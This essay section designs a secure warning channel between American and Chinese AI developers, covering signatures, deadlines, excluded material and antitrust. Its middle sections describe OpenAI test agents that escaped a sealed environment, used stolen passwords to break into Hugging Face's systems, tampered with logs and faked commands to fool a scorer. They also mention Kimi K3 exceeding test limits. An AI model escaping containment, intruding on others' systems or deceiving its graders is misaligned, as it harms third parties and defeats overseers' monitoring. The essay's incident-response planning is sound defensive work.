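Moonshot's staff would have good reason to distrust an unexpected email from Anthropic. Hackers linked to China approached American policy researchers while posing as an Anthropic employee and former US officials, then tried to steal access to the researchers' cloud accounts, according to DiMolfetta (2026) in *China-linked hackers posed as former US officials, Anthropic employee*. Criminals could target a Chinese developer in the same way.

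Digital signatures solve most of this problem. Each company creates a pair of cryptographic keys, keeps the private one and gives the other company the public one. The sender signs a message with its private key, and the recipient uses the sender's public key to check that nobody has forged or altered it. The officers should exchange public keys in person, for instance at a conference, because a hacker who can fake an email can also send a fake key.

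A signature doesn't protect against a stolen private key, so the recipient of an urgent message should also call the sender back on a number it already has. Laboratories should never use messages to ask the reader to log in, follow a link or run a program.

### How fast, and who else reads it

Four hours is a reasonable limit for acknowledging an urgent message, day or night, and three working days is enough for a hazard. The acknowledgement only needs to confirm that a person has read the message, so the officer can send it without waiting for a lawyer. In summer, 5 p.m. in San Francisco is 8 a.m. the next day in Beijing, so a warning that an American team sends at the end of its day will reach a Chinese team at the start of the next one.

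The sender can follow up with details later. NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of slides the Frontier Model Forum presented at a government workshop, warns against deadlines that leave no time for thorough analysis and against sharing arrangements that accidentally trigger a legal duty to report. In China, a vague mention of a "vulnerability" could trigger the two-day reporting rule, so the sender should state whether it is describing an ordinary software flaw.

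Neither company can promise to keep its government out of the channel, so each should tell the other at the start which government offices will routinely see messages.

### What may never be sent

Some material should stay out of the channel even when the sender thinks it would help:

- model weights and working attack code
- passwords
- unrepaired flaws in another company's product
- dangerous instructions that a model has produced
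- users' conversations
- prices, customers and unannounced products.

The companies should agree on this list before their first real warning, so that a well-meaning duty officer doesn't have to work it out alone at three in the morning.

### Direct, government-run or neutral?

| Channel | Likely speed | Who sees the message | How it could fail | Best use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | Hours, if both companies keep a duty officer | The two companies and any authority they tell | One company's managers or lawyers stop it from answering | A fault in one developer's model |
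| Government-run | Unknown | Officials in both countries | A political quarrel closes it | An accident that could look like a state attack |
| Neutral third party | Probably a day or more | The go-between as well | One side stops trusting it, or someone hacks it | Introductions and disputed findings |

A direct channel is best for the fine-tuned model, because the developer's engineers are the ones who can do something about it. It would also be the easiest channel for either company to drop. If Anthropic publishes another report on distillation, Moonshot's managers could tell the duty officer that same afternoon to stop replying.

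A neutral institute, perhaps in Singapore, could make the direct channel more reliable without carrying the warnings itself. It could keep the list of contacts, run the monthly tests and tell both companies if either misses two in a row. Since the companies would encrypt their messages, the institute wouldn't learn about any model's faults.

### The July attack, with a Chinese victim

OpenAI's accident in July is a good test of this design. OpenAI was measuring its agents' hacking skills in an environment meant to be sealed. According to AND Magazine's *The Intruder That Answers To No One*, the agents exploited a flaw in an internal service to reach the internet, collected exposed passwords belonging to Hugging Face users, and used them to break into parts of Hugging Face's production systems between July 11 and 13. About 700 agents took part, and OpenAI didn't notice until July 19.

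Suppose the victim had been a model-hosting company in Hangzhou. Its engineers would have found hundreds of coordinated intrusions and traced them to an American company's servers. They would have had no reason to think a test had gone wrong, and the Chinese officials they called might well have suspected the US government. This is LaRoche's problem, and nobody at OpenAI could have helped for six days after the attack ended, because nobody there knew about it.

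A channel that carries only confessions would therefore have been useless until July 19. The victim also needs a way to ask whether an attack came from someone's test. If the Hangzhou company could send that question to every laboratory on the channel, the events might have gone like this:

| Beijing time | What happens |
|---|---|
| July 13, 8 p.m. | The Hangzhou company notices the break-in and asks each laboratory whether it is running a hacking test. It includes the times and network addresses. |
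| July 14, midnight | OpenAI's duty officer acknowledges the question and starts checking the company's tests. |
| July 14, 8 p.m. | OpenAI finds the agents, stops the test and sends its first full message. It also tells CAISI, so that the US government can give Beijing the same account. |
| July 15, 8 p.m. | OpenAI sends a list of the affected accounts, without the passwords. |
| July 17, 8 p.m. | OpenAI sends a longer written account, and the companies agree on when to publish. |

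The message on the evening of July 14 could read:

> URGENT INCIDENT, CONFIRMED. Message 1 of 3. AI agents in one of our security tests escaped and entered your production systems between July 11 and 13. Nobody at OpenAI told them to. We have stopped the test and disconnected the agents. They used passwords belonging to your users. Please end all active sessions and require new passwords. We will send the names of the affected accounts within 24 hours. We don't yet know how many agents took part or whether they copied any data. Some of our records may be wrong, because the agents may have disguised what they did. We have informed the US Commerce Department's AI testing centre. Please tell us which authorities you have informed, and call us on the number we gave you in person.

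This timetable optimistically assumes that OpenAI found its agents five days earlier than it really did. The duty officer might also have checked the wrong test. Investigators from METR and Redwood Research found attempts to tamper with logs, and they found faked commands in roughly 7 percent of the transcripts they reviewed. The agents were trying to fool an automated scorer rather than people, but they could have fooled a tired engineer too.

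The message also doesn't prove that the attack was an accident, since a government that had ordered it could send the same one. A prompt admission with useful details is still more reassuring than six days of silence. OpenAI could be more convincing by letting an investigator the Chinese company trusts examine the agents' records.

The next such message could come from China. Moonshot's Kimi K3 is among the models that have acted outside the intended limits of safety tests, according to the German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety* (2026). American companies would then want a Chinese duty officer they could reach at night.

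### The four items, settled

The team in the case should send the two-page summary through the channel, marked as a hazard, with the test scores attached. It can send the test questions later if the developer asks for them and an export lawyer agrees. The model's full answers, the classifier code and the chat logs should stay at the laboratory.

Suppose the developer plans to publish the weights of its next version in eleven days. The team sends the summary on day one. If three working days pass without an acknowledgement, it asks Concordia AI or a cloud host for another contact. If the developer replies, the team asks it to repeat the fine-tuning on the new version before release. If the team still finds the fault in the published weights on day eleven, it sends the summary to the hosts that day.

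### Would it break antitrust law?

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, forbids competitors to make agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. China's Anti-Monopoly Law also restricts agreements between competitors. Lawyers may therefore be nervous about any private channel between two AI companies, particularly one that most of their competitors can't use.

A warning about a fault should raise few antitrust problems. In 2014 the US Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission said that antitrust law shouldn't be an obstacle to legitimate sharing of cybersecurity information, which is usually technical and very different from prices or business plans. The same reasoning applies to a model that gives dangerous help, although that isn't quite a cybersecurity threat. Lawyers can also use the Frontier Model Forum's confidential exchange as a template.

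The risk is greater when the companies discuss release dates. If Anthropic offered to hold back a model on condition that Moonshot did the same, regulators could see this as two competitors agreeing to give customers less choice. The team can avoid this problem by describing the danger, asking the developer to consider a delay and letting it decide for itself. A joint slowdown of the kind Amodei wants would need far more legal work, and probably the government's help.

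### Could the other side use warnings as intelligence?

A warning also reveals information about its sender. The Hangzhou company would learn from OpenAI's message that OpenAI's agents can break into a commercial network, and Chinese intelligence might learn it too. Similarly, a Chinese developer's frank reply about a weak safeguard could end up as evidence in a congressional report.

This is a good reason for the companies to limit what they send, but not to send nothing. In the case discussed, the warning is about the developer's own model, which the developer understands better than anyone. In the July example, the Chinese company already has the intruders' traces in its logs, and OpenAI mainly adds an explanation and a list of accounts. OpenAI would leave out the flaw that let the agents out of the test, because the Chinese company doesn't need to know it to protect itself.

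One company could also send false warnings to see how quickly the other responds and what it reveals. A short acknowledgement makes this fairly pointless, since it shows only that someone is monitoring the channel.

### What if the warning is wrong?

A false alarm could delay a product launch, and a Chinese developer that loses a week because of an American competitor's mistake will suspect that the alarm was deliberate. After two or three false alarms, the duty officer may stop reading the messages carefully.

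The recipient of a warning should only be obliged to acknowledge it. The sender should state how confident it is, describe a test that the recipient can repeat, and send a correction as soon as it finds an error. If two engineers need a day to check each warning, ten false alarms a year would take 20 engineer-days. That is little work for a developer that publishes its weights, because it can't recall them afterward.

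False alarms about attacks are more dangerous because a government might act on one before anybody has checked it. A laboratory that suspects another company's agents should protect its own systems immediately, but it should ask that company about its suspicion, as the Hangzhou company did, and wait for the answer before publicly blaming anyone.
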